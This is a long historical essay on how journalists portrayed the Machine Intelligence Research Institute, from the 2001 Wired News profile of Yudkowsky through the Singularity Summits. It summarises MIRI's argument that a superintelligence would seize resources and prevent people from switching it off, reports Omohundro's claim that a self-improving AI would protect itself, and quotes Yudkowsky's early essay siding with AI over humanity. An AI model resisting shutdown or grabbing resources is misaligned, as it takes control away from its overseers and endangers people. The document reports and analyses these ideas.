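# How the press has portrayed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2001 to 2026

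## The institute and its changes of purpose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Its leaders expect such a system to kill everyone. Three people founded the institute in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Their purpose was nearly the opposite of today's, as they wanted to build a smarter-than-human machine as soon as they could. In between, the institute ran conferences, gathered an online following and spent several years on mathematics. Journalists have written about it in all of these phases, and a reader who doesn't know this history could think the articles are about different organisations.

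### The first plan and the turn to Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged twenty, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (Timelines). He had already explained in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) how to reach the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. (Other writers use the word for a supposed future point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes unpredictable.) His method was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself, using each improvement to make the next. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that a war fought with nanotechnology would destroy humanity first. A nonprofit would collect donations and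 pay for the prototype.

The groups whose reactions worried Yudkowsky included journalists and television reporters, and his conditions for the safest path included "no fad television programs about the Singularity". He expected opponents to accuse the project of plotting the end of humanity, no matter what its members said. He also wanted its supporters to be ready to fight or evade AI regulation.

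The hurry rested on an assumption, which MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its chief executive Malo Bourgon, describes as the belief that greater-than-human intelligence brings greater-than-human morality with it. If that were true, nobody would need to work out how to give such a machine good values.

Yudkowsky abandoned the assumption in stages. The institute already listed Friendly AI among its subjects in April 2001, when it announced its charitable status in a notice on the Foresight Institute's page *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. Two months later, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) defined the term as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. A machine could meet this definition through its behaviour alone, without copying the human instinct for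 friendship. The definition also excludes safety measures that depend on the AI staying unintelligent or believing falsehoods, since these would fail as the system improved.

He considered a sceptic's example in which an AI, asked to solve a famous mathematical problem, turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. He answered that an AI which fully understood human judgements about friendliness might need no compromises in its design. At that point he treated the danger as an engineering problem he expected to solve.

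In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised that they would have ended in disaster. Even after he had accepted Friendly AI as a consideration, he wrote, he had not emotionally believed that the project could fail. Bourgon dates the institute's change of focus to around 2003. So when Wired News wrote about the institute in 2001, Yudkowsky was already talking about danger but did not yet emotionally believe in it.

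Researchers now call the problem alignment: making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. That name arrived more than a decade afterwards.

### The Bay Area and the rationalists

By May 2004 the institute had an executive director, Tyler Emerson, and an advocacy director, Michael Anissimov, according to its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004). On 2 February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. The move suited its original plan, which had named Silicon Valley millionaires as the most likely long-term source of money, and the investor Peter Thiel was matching donations by the end of that year. The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University in May 2006. It grew into an annual conference on AI, robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine, and for six years it was the institute's main way of reaching the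 public.

Yudkowsky was meanwhile building a different audience. In 2003 he had told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book about rationality. Instead, starting in 2006, he wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. The first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used the posts to launch a community site, LessWrong.

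The people who gathered around these writings, the rationalists, study how human judgement goes wrong and try to correct their own. Many of them came to share Yudkowsky's concern about AI. In 2009 the institute, then abbreviated as SIAI, openly described LessWrong as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". In 2010 Yudkowsky also began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and Timelines records that several of the larger donors first came across the institute through this fan fiction. The rationalists are a readership that overlaps with the institute, which is a separate organisation with employees, a board and a budget.

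Emerson left in early 2009, and Michael Vassar then served as president until 2012. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November.

### A new name and a turn to mathematics

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had co-founded. In Singularity University's press release, Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that the institute would change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013. Its market research had pointed to a bland name. Researchers in particular had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and MIRI noted that university laboratories tend to have very general names. A month later MIRI's *Welcome to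 Intelligence.org* (2013) introduced a new website with a press kit and said the site's design reflected a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

The larger decision came in April, when MIRI (2013) said it would put less effort into public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Muehlhauser doubted that more outreach would achieve much. He added that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge were taking up the subject with a prestige MIRI could not match, and cited the press coverage the Cambridge centre had received the previous November. MIRI had already spun off its rationality training as the Center for Applied Rationality.

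The case for mathematics was partly about reputation. Essays on AI strategy are speculative and rest on assumptions that many academics reject, but a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without worrying about whether AI will destroy the world. Muehlhauser reported that the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog. One clearly defined problem was the "Löbian obstacle", which concerns an AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version will act well. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, prevents a consistent formal system from proving in general that whatever it proves is true, so the AI cannot straightforwardly justify trusting a successor that reasons by the same rules.

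MIRI later grouped such work under the name agent foundations, meaning mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs, make decisions and modify itself. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem on its own, so the institute's mission was to "just go do it".

Nate Soares, a former Google software engineer, was the primary author of most of the agent foundations agenda, according to MIRI's *Our Team* page. Krakovna (2015), in *MIRI's New Executive Director*, reported in May 2015 that Soares would succeed Muehlhauser, who was leaving for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Soares took over in June. MIRI had already planned to keep cutting its outreach and to leave most of it to groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT and to the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, according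 to *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014). The magazine features of the following years therefore portray an institute that had chosen to leave most publicity to others.

### From research to public warning

In 2017 MIRI's leaders came to think that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. They added a second line of research, which involved more engineering and was mostly unpublished. Its aim was to find a basis for AI that people could align without relying on the machine-learning methods then driving the field. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not say whether it failed because of the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

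That verdict applied to the work begun in 2017, not to the earlier mathematics, and MIRI's researchers were still publishing theory of that kind in 2020. Bourgon made a broader admission in 2024, writing that the whole field had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". MIRI now concedes in its account of its own history that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

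The public reaction to ChatGPT in 2023 revived the leadership. Soares said that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay in *Time* was widely read, and Bourgon went to a US Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened by asking those present for their p(doom), the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The same year, Bourgon became chief executive, Soares president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. MIRI said Yudkowsky's new position reflected the "de facto reality" that his views carried great weight in its strategy.

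In a January 2024 update, Bourgon put policy first, with communications in support of it, and ranked research below both. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until human understanding of it had changed drastically. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. Bourgon wrote that these efforts seemed very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was what MIRI did best over the longer run, and expected more from persuading decision-makers at the AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within three years.

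The *2024 Communications Strategy*, written by Gretta Duleba, followed in May. It gave MIRI's objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She declined, accepting that MIRI might lose invitations in the short term, and wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as respectable. MIRI planned "a short, powerful book for general audiences". It also said that it was not trying to increase Yudkowsky's fame, "quite the opposite", and hoped to find another spokesperson, partly because so much already depended on his time and energy. MIRI later recalled having two communications staff at the start of 2024.

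In December, MIRI (2024) stated that without an international effort to suspend frontier AI research, an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely". Although the campaign was meant to rely less on Yudkowsky, he and Soares co-wrote its main product, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which was published in September 2025.

### The argument that superintelligence would be lethal

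MIRI sets out the reasoning at length in *The Problem* (2024), which begins by claiming that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, engineers can add hardware at will, and an AI that can improve its own design can use each improvement to make the next. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, because finishing long and difficult tasks requires choosing actions for their results and getting around obstacles. Those goals would very probably be wrong, since developers do not know how to make a system reliably adopt the goals they intend. Almost any goal would give an AI a use for more energy, matter and computing power, and a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Even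 an AI that hated no one would come into conflict with people, because they need the same resources and could interfere, and they would lose to something far more capable. MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction, and that only an aggressive response from governments can avert it.

The conclusion is conditional and doesn't specify a date. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a human in every area, was nine years, and one said fifty-two. The confidence that nobody will solve alignment in time is also open to challenge. One reader who commented on Bourgon's update guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches, many of them starting from similar ideas.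 If that is right, the slow progress so far is weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. Critics often call people who expect extinction "doomers". MIRI's leaders do expect it on the present course, but they also think that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, and want humanity to build it once someone knows how to do so safely.

### The choice of cases

Articles that quote Yudkowsky or Soares for only a line or two show little about how the press has portrayed the institute. The cases that follow therefore either portray MIRI or its leaders at length or established a description that other writers repeated. They run from the 2001 Wired News story to the features and reviews that accompanied and followed the book.

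## Wired News, 2001: "Making HAL Your Pal"

In April 2001, after eight months of writing, Yudkowsky finished the first version of his design for a benevolent AI. It ran to 740 kilobytes, about the length of a long book. On 18 April, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) invited academics and futurists to comment on it before its formal launch in June as *Creating Friendly AI*. About fifteen hours later, the online news service Wired News published a profile of him, Declan McCullagh's *Making HAL Your Pal* (2001). The title refers to the computer that turns against its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

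### How McCullagh told the story

McCullagh opened by writing that Yudkowsky, then 21, had devoted his young life to "an undeniably unusual pursuit", planning for computers far smarter than people. He explained in a few lines why this was a worry, writing that a machine that was smart enough and had the means to harm people might decide it didn't need them. He described the remedy in one sentence, as unconditional "friendliness" built into the AI as surely as genes are built into humans.

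McCullagh described Yudkowsky as a self-proclaimed "genius" living in Atlanta who had opted out of high school and college. He cited Yudkowsky's score of 1410 on the SAT, the American college admission test, as evidence of ability and said it was not far below the average at Stanford or MIT. He called Yudkowsky a skilled if verbose writer and an avid reader of science fiction. According to McCullagh, Yudkowsky had skipped school because he thought unfriendly AI might arrive at any moment, leaving no time for an ordinary adolescence.

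McCullagh then traced the history of the Singularity from the mathematician John von Neumann to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who expected it between 2005 and 2030. Yudkowsky said he had found his life's work at eleven, on page 47 of a Vinge book. McCullagh described him as an activist trying to speed the Singularity's arrival and quoted one of his essays: "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." Yudkowsky also wrote in the essay that if it came to "Us or Them", he was with Them.

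Later in the article, McCullagh reported Yudkowsky's alarming predictions. Yudkowsky would not be surprised if the next day's sunrise were the last before something turned the Earth and Sun into computing hardware. When a researcher started a program he hoped would resemble AI, Yudkowsky believed there was a 5 percent chance that the Singularity was about to happen. When a firm said it might shut down its search software, Webmind, Yudkowsky asked a mailing list whether anyone had tried telling the program that it was about to die. McCullagh thought such earnestness owed more to science fiction than to computer science.

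McCullagh did include some more sober material. Yudkowsky wanted his guidelines to do for AI what the Foresight Institute's had done for nanotechnology, where one rule was that nanobots should not replicate outside a laboratory. He said that if AI took another fifty years, there would be fifty years to plan. But McCullagh ended by comparing Yudkowsky to a science fiction character and quoting an autobiographical essay in which Yudkowsky wrote "I think that I can save the world" and added that he was the only one who could make the effort.

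McCullagh wrote very little in the article about the Singularity Institute as an organisation. He didn't report how many people worked there, who paid for it or who else had founded it. Brian Atkins, a co-founder, appears only as the photographer.

### Two critics and the missing code

McCullagh asked researchers what they thought of the document. One, whom he described only as well known, answered, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Readers had no way to judge how much this opinion was worth, because they couldn't look up the researcher's field. Unless McCullagh had sent out an advance copy, the researcher also had less than a day to read a book-length text.

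Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, said on the record that the obstacles to building any reasonably intelligent system were so enormous that making it friendly would be relatively easy by comparison. This was the only real argument against the project that McCullagh got from anyone he asked. But building an intelligent system and directing it could both be hard, and Yudkowsky's case depended on the second being hard too. McCullagh printed no direct reply to Halevy. The remark about fifty years of planning comes much later in the article and is about when to start the work, not how difficult it would be.

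The lack of code was a fairer basis for judging the institute. McCullagh wrote that Yudkowsky's life had included endless theorising and little programming, and quoted him conceding that the institute had no code yet. Yudkowsky also claimed that it had "something that is pretty near the code level", which any fairly advanced AI project could readily implement. That was a large claim for an untested design, and it gave sceptics good reason to ask for a demonstration.

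Some of those sceptics shared his interests. On a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits, Eugene Leitl and Adrian Tymes both sided with the anonymous critic that same day. Tymes thought the system had promise. Months earlier he had offered to help build part of it, and Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for notes that had still not appeared. Tymes wrote that either Yudkowsky was managing his information badly or the notes didn't exist. He urged Yudkowsky to publish whatever he had, even if it was incomplete, so that other people could find the gaps.

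Yudkowsky answered that the institute had one full-time person, who had been busy with *Friendly AI*. He also said he had visited Webmind, where the AI designer Ben Goertzel asked him how to make a Friendly version of the existing system, and that he had produced a paper with diagrams in about a week. Then Webmind collapsed, and the institute lost what he called its potential test case. Readers of McCullagh's article could take Yudkowsky for an onlooker who had mistaken a search program for a mind, and they were not told that he had been trying to get his design into a working AI project.

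### "Too much about me"

Yudkowsky wrote to McCullagh early that afternoon. With his permission, McCullagh sent an excerpt to Politech, his mailing list on politics and technology, under the heading *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (2001). Yudkowsky liked the article's title and summary, but he felt that, from the first sentence, there was "too much about me", including whether he was a nice person, and too little about Friendly AI. He preferred to be just another author's name than to let his life story get in the institute's way. He was still reluctant to be the focus in 2025, when The New York Times profiled him.

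He was right about the balance, though McCullagh had some excuse for it. Yudkowsky had written the document and was the institute's only full-time staff member, and readers reasonably want to know who is making an extraordinary claim. Along with the biography, McCullagh included von Neumann, Vinge, the philosopher John Searle's doubts about whether machines can understand anything, and the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which left less room for the proposal.

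McCullagh defined the Singularity as the point at which progress accelerates so sharply that prediction becomes futile. The institute used the word more narrowly, but Yudkowsky still exaggerated when he complained that the article contained nothing about what the Singularity is.

His strongest complaint is that the article left his ideas unexplained. A notice on the Foresight Institute's site, *Friendly AI now open for commentary*, presented the document as the first specific proposal for how a benevolent AI would work. According to the notice, the design would hold up even if the AI rewrote its own source code or stopped depending on people. McCullagh's article included none of this. The only technical statement he took from Yudkowsky's writing was about the kind of multiprocessor hardware on which AI would first run, which has little to do with friendliness.

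Yudkowsky had hoped to see a mention of "probabilistic supergoals". A supergoal is a goal that an AI pursues for its own sake and that its other goals serve. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI treats its supergoals as probably right, not certainly right. It treats what the programmers tell it about good and bad as evidence that it can weigh and later revise, so a programmer's mistake need not become permanent. In July, Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "pre-programmed friendliness". He explained that the AI was meant to absorb the thinking people use to develop and correct their goals, and that copying one person's goals at one moment would not be enough.

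The announcement of 18 April included a full table of contents, from which a reporter could have learned a good deal. Yudkowsky devoted an early chapter to the argument that selfishness and retaliation are products of human evolution, which an AI would not automatically share. He also named several ways a design might fail, including "wireheading", in which an AI stimulates its own sense of reward instead of doing what the reward was for, and a "subgoal stomp", in which a subgoal displaces the goal it was meant to serve. In a chapter on policy, he marked regulation and relinquishment of the technology with minus signs and selective support with a plus sign, nearly the reverse of what MIRI now asks of governments.

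McCullagh had little time to read such a long text, and a news story could not have covered much of it. But Yudkowsky offered one sentence that would have fitted, saying that Friendliness is what the AI wants to do, not something imposed on it. McCullagh's comparison with Asimov suggested the opposite. He cited the Three Laws as a familiar example of rules that keep smart computers within limits humans approve, then wrote that Yudkowsky "takes it a step further". Yudkowsky was in fact proposing an alternative to such rules, and had warned on a mailing list as early as December 1996 that Laws of Robotics could backfire badly.

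Yudkowsky protested that the institute said everywhere that it had no code and was begging for money to start writing some. This was partly unfair to McCullagh, who had quoted him saying there was no code. Much of Yudkowsky's anger was directed at other people, who were furious with the institute for publishing a design before it had a program. But McCullagh did leave out the lack of funding, and the omission made the missing code look more like idleness. Five days later, Yudkowsky was still asking his critics on the mailing list to discuss the document he had written instead of the unwritten programming language.

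He didn't object to the hostile quotation. He wrote that a distinguished scientist's hostility neither proves nor disproves a controversial theory, and that people have to judge the theory by its content. That was fair, but the article included almost none of that content, so readers couldn't judge the theory from it.

### Two disputed numbers

The reply also said that Yudkowsky had taken the SAT at eleven, which McCullagh had omitted. Yudkowsky had said so publicly in 1999, specifying that he took the ordinary test in 1991. McCullagh gave the score without the age and compared it with the scores of Stanford and MIT students, who generally take the test in their late teens. This made a startling score for a child look like a respectable one for a university applicant. Yudkowsky didn't ask for a correction, and said he relied on his present work for his credentials. He later played down the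 score in *The ways of child prodigies* (2005), writing that at eleven he had been nothing like a high school graduate with the same score, because he knew more in some ways and less in others.

The 5 percent prediction is a more serious matter, and in a later comment on LessWrong, Yudkowsky called McCullagh's sentence "a LIE" and told readers never to trust him. By his account, he had said that when the AI researcher Douglas Lenat switched on Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules, Lenat *ought* to have allowed a 5 percent chance that it would improve itself explosively. Yudkowsky wrote that he was four at the time and could not have said anything about it.

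If Yudkowsky remembered his own post correctly, McCullagh had presented a judgement about how careful a programmer should have been as a young man's excitement over somebody's new program. That was a bad error, and it made Yudkowsky look gullible. It doesn't prove that McCullagh lied, since a careless paraphrase would produce the same sentence. Yudkowsky doesn't complain about the error in the excerpt of his reply that went out on Politech, but McCullagh had cut the exchange before circulating it.

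### The early essays as evidence

McCullagh attributed the "first allegiance" quotation to "one essay", without giving its title or date, and marked a cut in the middle of the quotation. The essay's date matters because Yudkowsky's opinions were changing quickly. In November 1996, aged seventeen, Yudkowsky announced a web page that offered an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The following month he wrote that superintelligences would be ethical and would spare humanity if human lives had objective meaning. If human lives had no such meaning, he didn't care, ethically speaking, whether people "get ground up for spare atoms". He believed they did have meaning, so he expected to survive.

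Two years later he had lost that confidence. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that he had no idea what superintelligences would want, and that the ultimate good might require breaking humanity up for its atoms. The essay McCullagh quoted contains the same phrase and the same admission of ignorance, so it probably dates from about 1998 or slightly later. Yudkowsky also warned in *Singularity Analysis* that trying to program human goals into an AI was incredibly dangerous and that nobody must attempt it. By 2001 he had spent eight months working out how to shape an AI's goals.

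McCullagh presented a plan to protect people from AI and a promise to side with the AI against them as one set of beliefs. Dating the quotation would have helped readers see that its author had been changing his mind.

Yudkowsky was still changing his view when the article appeared. That same day he revised *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), his statement of what supporters of the Singularity believe. In the revised version he wrote that he had once been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and that with Friendly AI things had become "a bit more complicated". He still thought his earlier view was "probably true". He also kept a passage arguing that even a Singularity certain to exterminate humanity might be a goal everyone could share, since dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. The quotation in Wired News was old and badly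 labelled, but it didn't misrepresent him as much as its age suggests.

He disowned this outlook in the following years. In 2008 he admitted that his 1997 proposals would have ended in disaster. The admission is part of a series of eleven posts about his thinking up to 2003, which the LessWrong Wiki lists under the heading *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. One of the posts is titled *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*.

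Yudkowsky's reply to McCullagh was much more modest than the boast about saving the world. He said that he did not necessarily expect to succeed and was taking the actions with the best available chance. But in *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a later post on LessWrong, a critic quoted him as still saying that he knew of no one else who could do part of his work. The critic argued that outsiders could not check such claims and that many would hear them as a bid for status. McCullagh had found a real habit of Yudkowsky's, and the journalists who went on writing about him as a saviour did not invent that image.

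The other descriptions that McCullagh introduced are less well supported. "Dropout", the usual shorthand for Yudkowsky's schooling, is less accurate than McCullagh's own wording, since Yudkowsky never went to high school. McCullagh quoted the single word "genius" and gave no source for it. In his 2005 post, Yudkowsky said he had always disliked being called a "young genius" because he wanted to do things that would be impressive at any age. He did not quite deny being a genius, and the label lasted. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile review of his 2025 book, still calls him the "self-described 'genius'".

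## Coverage of the Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2012

Between 2006 and 2012, most reporters who wrote about the Singularity Institute were covering the Singularity Summit conference, and they wrote about its speakers. The institute got a good deal of publicity from this, though much of the coverage was about other people and their ideas.

### Why reporters came

The first Summit was a one-day event at Stanford in May 2006. It was free and drew 1,300 people, as Tom Abate reported in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence* (2007), his preview of the second Summit for the San Francisco Chronicle. The headline speaker was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out in 2005. In September 2007 the institute moved the event to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco and charged $50 for two days. A weekend ticket for the 2009 Summit in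 New York cost $498, and a two-day pass for the 2012 Summit, back in San Francisco, cost $795.

Estimates of the 2007 audience differ. Abate expected more than 700 people. Ronald Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the number at about 600. Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, put it at about 1,000 and said more than 40 media outlets attended. Omohundro spoke at the event and sat on the institute's advisory board, and the theatre had only 962 seats, so his audience figure is probably a little high. Even half as many outlets would have been a big turnout for a small nonprofit that worked mainly on theory.

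The summits gave reporters a date, a venue, famous people to quote and robots to write about. Courtney Boyd Myers reported in Forbes (*Machine Intelligence*, 2009) that a talk on the future of the car industry was one of the crowd's favourites in New York, partly because it included videos of robotic cars. Friendly AI offered no comparable visuals. The institute also wanted the publicity. Tyler Emerson, then its executive director, told Abate that Thiel's money was enough to raise the organisation's profile with events like the summit.

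Most of the programme had little to do with the institute's own work, so a reporter could fill an article from it without explaining Friendly AI. The science writer Carl Zimmer, in *Can You Live Forever?*, described the Summits as mixing talks by Kurzweil and other advocates with talks by scientists working on everything "from robot cars to gene therapy". Even a sympathetic listener might struggle to report on a Summit. The blogger at Science and Reason (*Is the singularity near?*, 2006) went to Stanford intending to write about the day, but two months later couldn't think of much useful to say. The blogger agreed with Douglas Hofstadter, a sceptical cognitive scientist who spoke there, that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion, and could not yet see much "science" in it.

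### Thiel, Kurzweil or Yudkowsky

Abate had also previewed the 2006 Summit in an article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted as *Smarter than thou?* The first person he quoted, Yudkowsky, said that a self-improving intelligence could be "very, very good if we get it right" and correspondingly bad if not. This fairly summarized the institute's view, since it made the outcome depend on what people did beforehand.

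A year later Abate built his article around Thiel, the financier and PayPal co-founder who was paying for much of the event. Abate asked why anyone should take AI seriously when its promoters had oversold it for so long. Thiel answered that the pendulum had swung too far and people now underestimated it. Emerson spoke for the institute. Abate mentioned Yudkowsky, who had never been to high school, only as the "South Bay mathematician" who had co-founded it and got on well with Thiel over dinner. The article's tone was neutral and slightly amused, and it called Thiel and the others "scientific soul-searchers".

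Marcus Wohlsen of the Associated Press covered the same Summit in an article that Fox News published in one version as *Scientists fear day computers become smarter than humans*. It ended with Yudkowsky's argument that not knowing the exact day when AI would arrive was "no excuse for closing your eyes". Wohlsen defined the Singularity, presented the case for it, included a few jokes at its expense, and didn't take sides.

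Myers presented Kurzweil as the centre of the 2009 Summit, calling him the Singularity's "main man" and reporting wild applause when he came on stage. Myers described Thiel as a donor and a speaker on the economy. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, said that people living after the Singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are today. Myers did not mention Yudkowsky.

Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, reported the work or opinions of eleven participants without centering his article on any of them. He used Yudkowsky's talk to explain why they seemed to be discussing different things. Yudkowsky had distinguished three meanings of "Singularity". In Vinge's, the future becomes impossible to foresee once something smarter than people is shaping it. In Kurzweil's, information technology keeps accelerating until people merge with it. The third came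 from the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that an intelligence able to improve intelligence would set off a feedback loop. Yudkowsky illustrated it with a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, which could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Good's idea was the closest to the institute's work, but few other reporters distinguished it from Kurzweil's.

Ben Popper of The Verge attended the last Summit the institute ran, in October 2012. His opening, which the Lifeboat Foundation (2012) reposted, describes Julia Galef, president of the Center for Applied Rationality, speaking beneath a giant still from *Blade Runner* about humans as survival machines that DNA had built to copy itself. Popper wrote that the audience worked in careers that depended on data and that the talks were full of equations and charts, but that the conversation kept drifting towards "the larger,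 unanswerable questions of life".

### What the institute was for

Few of these writers explained what the institute was trying to do. Abate called it an "AI ethics outfit", and Myers said only that it organised the event. She ended by saying that the speakers promised to keep working "to guarantee our survival", a description that applied equally to car builders and anti-ageing researchers. She found their vision "a little horrifying at times" but well meant, which was lenient given that her article had also mocked them.

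Wohlsen did report that Yudkowsky worked on "friendly artificial intelligence". He added that Yudkowsky's greatest fear was of a brilliant inventor creating a self-improving, amoral AI that "turns hostile". The first part is close to Yudkowsky's position, but the word "hostile" suggests a machine that comes to hate people. A writer for the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve did better in *The Intelligent Universe* (2010), which describes a superintelligence built to make paperclips. It might take people apart for their atoms without having anything against them. (The same writer named Emerson as a co-founder of the institute in place of Brian and Sabine Atkins.)

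Bailey described the institute's purpose most accurately, writing that its chief goal was to make sure that whatever smarter-than-human AI emerged would be friendly to humans. He also reported the reasoning that made this seem urgent, Omohundro's argument at the Summit that a self-improving AI would behave like a perfectly rational economic agent. It would protect itself and seek more resources, which could make it a dangerous competitor for humans. In 2007, readers of Reason therefore got much of the argument that MIRI makes today.

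Bailey then considered what to do about it. One proposal was to give up on building such machines. Another, from James Hughes of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, was to treat them like nuclear weapons and let only governments own them. Bailey called governments "superhuman psychopaths" and didn't trust them with the machines. He also doubted that anyone could permanently stop people from building AI in secret. If no one could, he concluded, "we should all hope for and support the Singularity Institute's efforts" to create a friendly AI first.

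Bailey's coverage was about as favourable as any the institute received in these years. If nobody can prevent dangerous AI, it would be good for someone to build safe AI first, but Bailey gave no reason to think that this institute could do it, and he reported nothing about its staff or progress. MIRI has since abandoned the plan he endorsed and now asks governments for the kind of prohibition he thought unenforceable.

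### The sceptics

Reporters easily found people who doubted the Singularity, but most of the doubts were about Kurzweil's forecasts. Bailey cited Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, who spoke at the Summit. Norvig pointed out that the world economy had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year over the past century and that gains in life expectancy had not accelerated either. Kurzweil replied that he was talking mainly about information technology, and that economic figures do not reflect how much products have improved. The institute's case did not depend on who was right, because an AI that could redesign itself would be just as dangerous in an economy that was growing steadily.

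Myers wrote that many computer scientists and engineers remained sceptical, and she wrote of the "cargo-cult enthusiasm" around the idea. She quoted one person, Ariel Rabkin, a third-year doctoral student at Berkeley who hadn't attended. Rabkin said that AI comparable to humans was "really hard" and nowhere close, and that nobody he worked with ever mentioned the Singularity. His comments are useful evidence of how little attention the subject got in an ordinary computer science department in 2009. But like Halevy in 2001, he was talking about how hard such a machine would be to build, while the institute was worried about what would happen afterwards.

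Wohlsen did not name the critics he cited, just as McCullagh did not name his well-known researcher. Wohlsen wrote that they complained believers were obsessed with "techno-salvation" and "techno-holocaust", and he credited "some wags" with the word "nerdocalypse". A headline writer at The Independent reused the joke three years later.

In The Independent's article on the 2010 Summit, *Revenge of the nerds*, Demis Hassabis raised the objection most relevant to the institute. Hassabis, then a neuroscientist in London and later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expected amazing breakthroughs by 2020 but did not count himself a believer in the Singularity, which he found "a bit Californian". He said AI was so far from being dangerous that researchers needed to do a lot more work before they could properly analyse what the dangers might be. If he was right, the institute was studying its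 problem too early to make progress. The article included no reply from the institute.

Zimmer tested the claims more thoroughly than anyone else who wrote about the Summits. After the New York meeting he visited researchers working on the technologies involved, and none of them took Kurzweil's vision of the future seriously. He also checked Kurzweil's old predictions. Some had come true, such as a computer beating the world chess champion by 1998, but a prediction that new treatments would greatly reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease by 2009 had failed. When he rang experts, however, they "didn't laugh and hang up the phone". Martha Farah, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought some people were too quick to dismiss the idea. Zimmer's reporting was careful, but almost all of it was about brains and immortality, and he did not examine Friendly AI.

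### "The rapture of the nerds"

Comparing the Singularity to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven shortly before the end of the world, was already an old joke in 2008. That year, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the Singularity. The opening essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*, discussed the "creed of the singularitarians" and reminded readers that others had called the Singularity "the rapture of the geeks". It also complained of a steady stream of "respectful and essentially credulous articles" in the science press.

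The writer mostly questioned the believers' motives. People have always wanted to escape death, and the believers predicted that the necessary technology would arrive within a period "so conveniently short" that they might live to benefit. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it applies to people who hope to upload their minds into computers. The writer named Kurzweil as their leading spokesman and didn't name the Singularity Institute. The writer also acknowledged that some versions of the idea didn't include eternal life. Wishful thinking is a poor explanation for Yudkowsky's fear that AI could kill everyone, although it could help explain why he had once expected the machines to be good.

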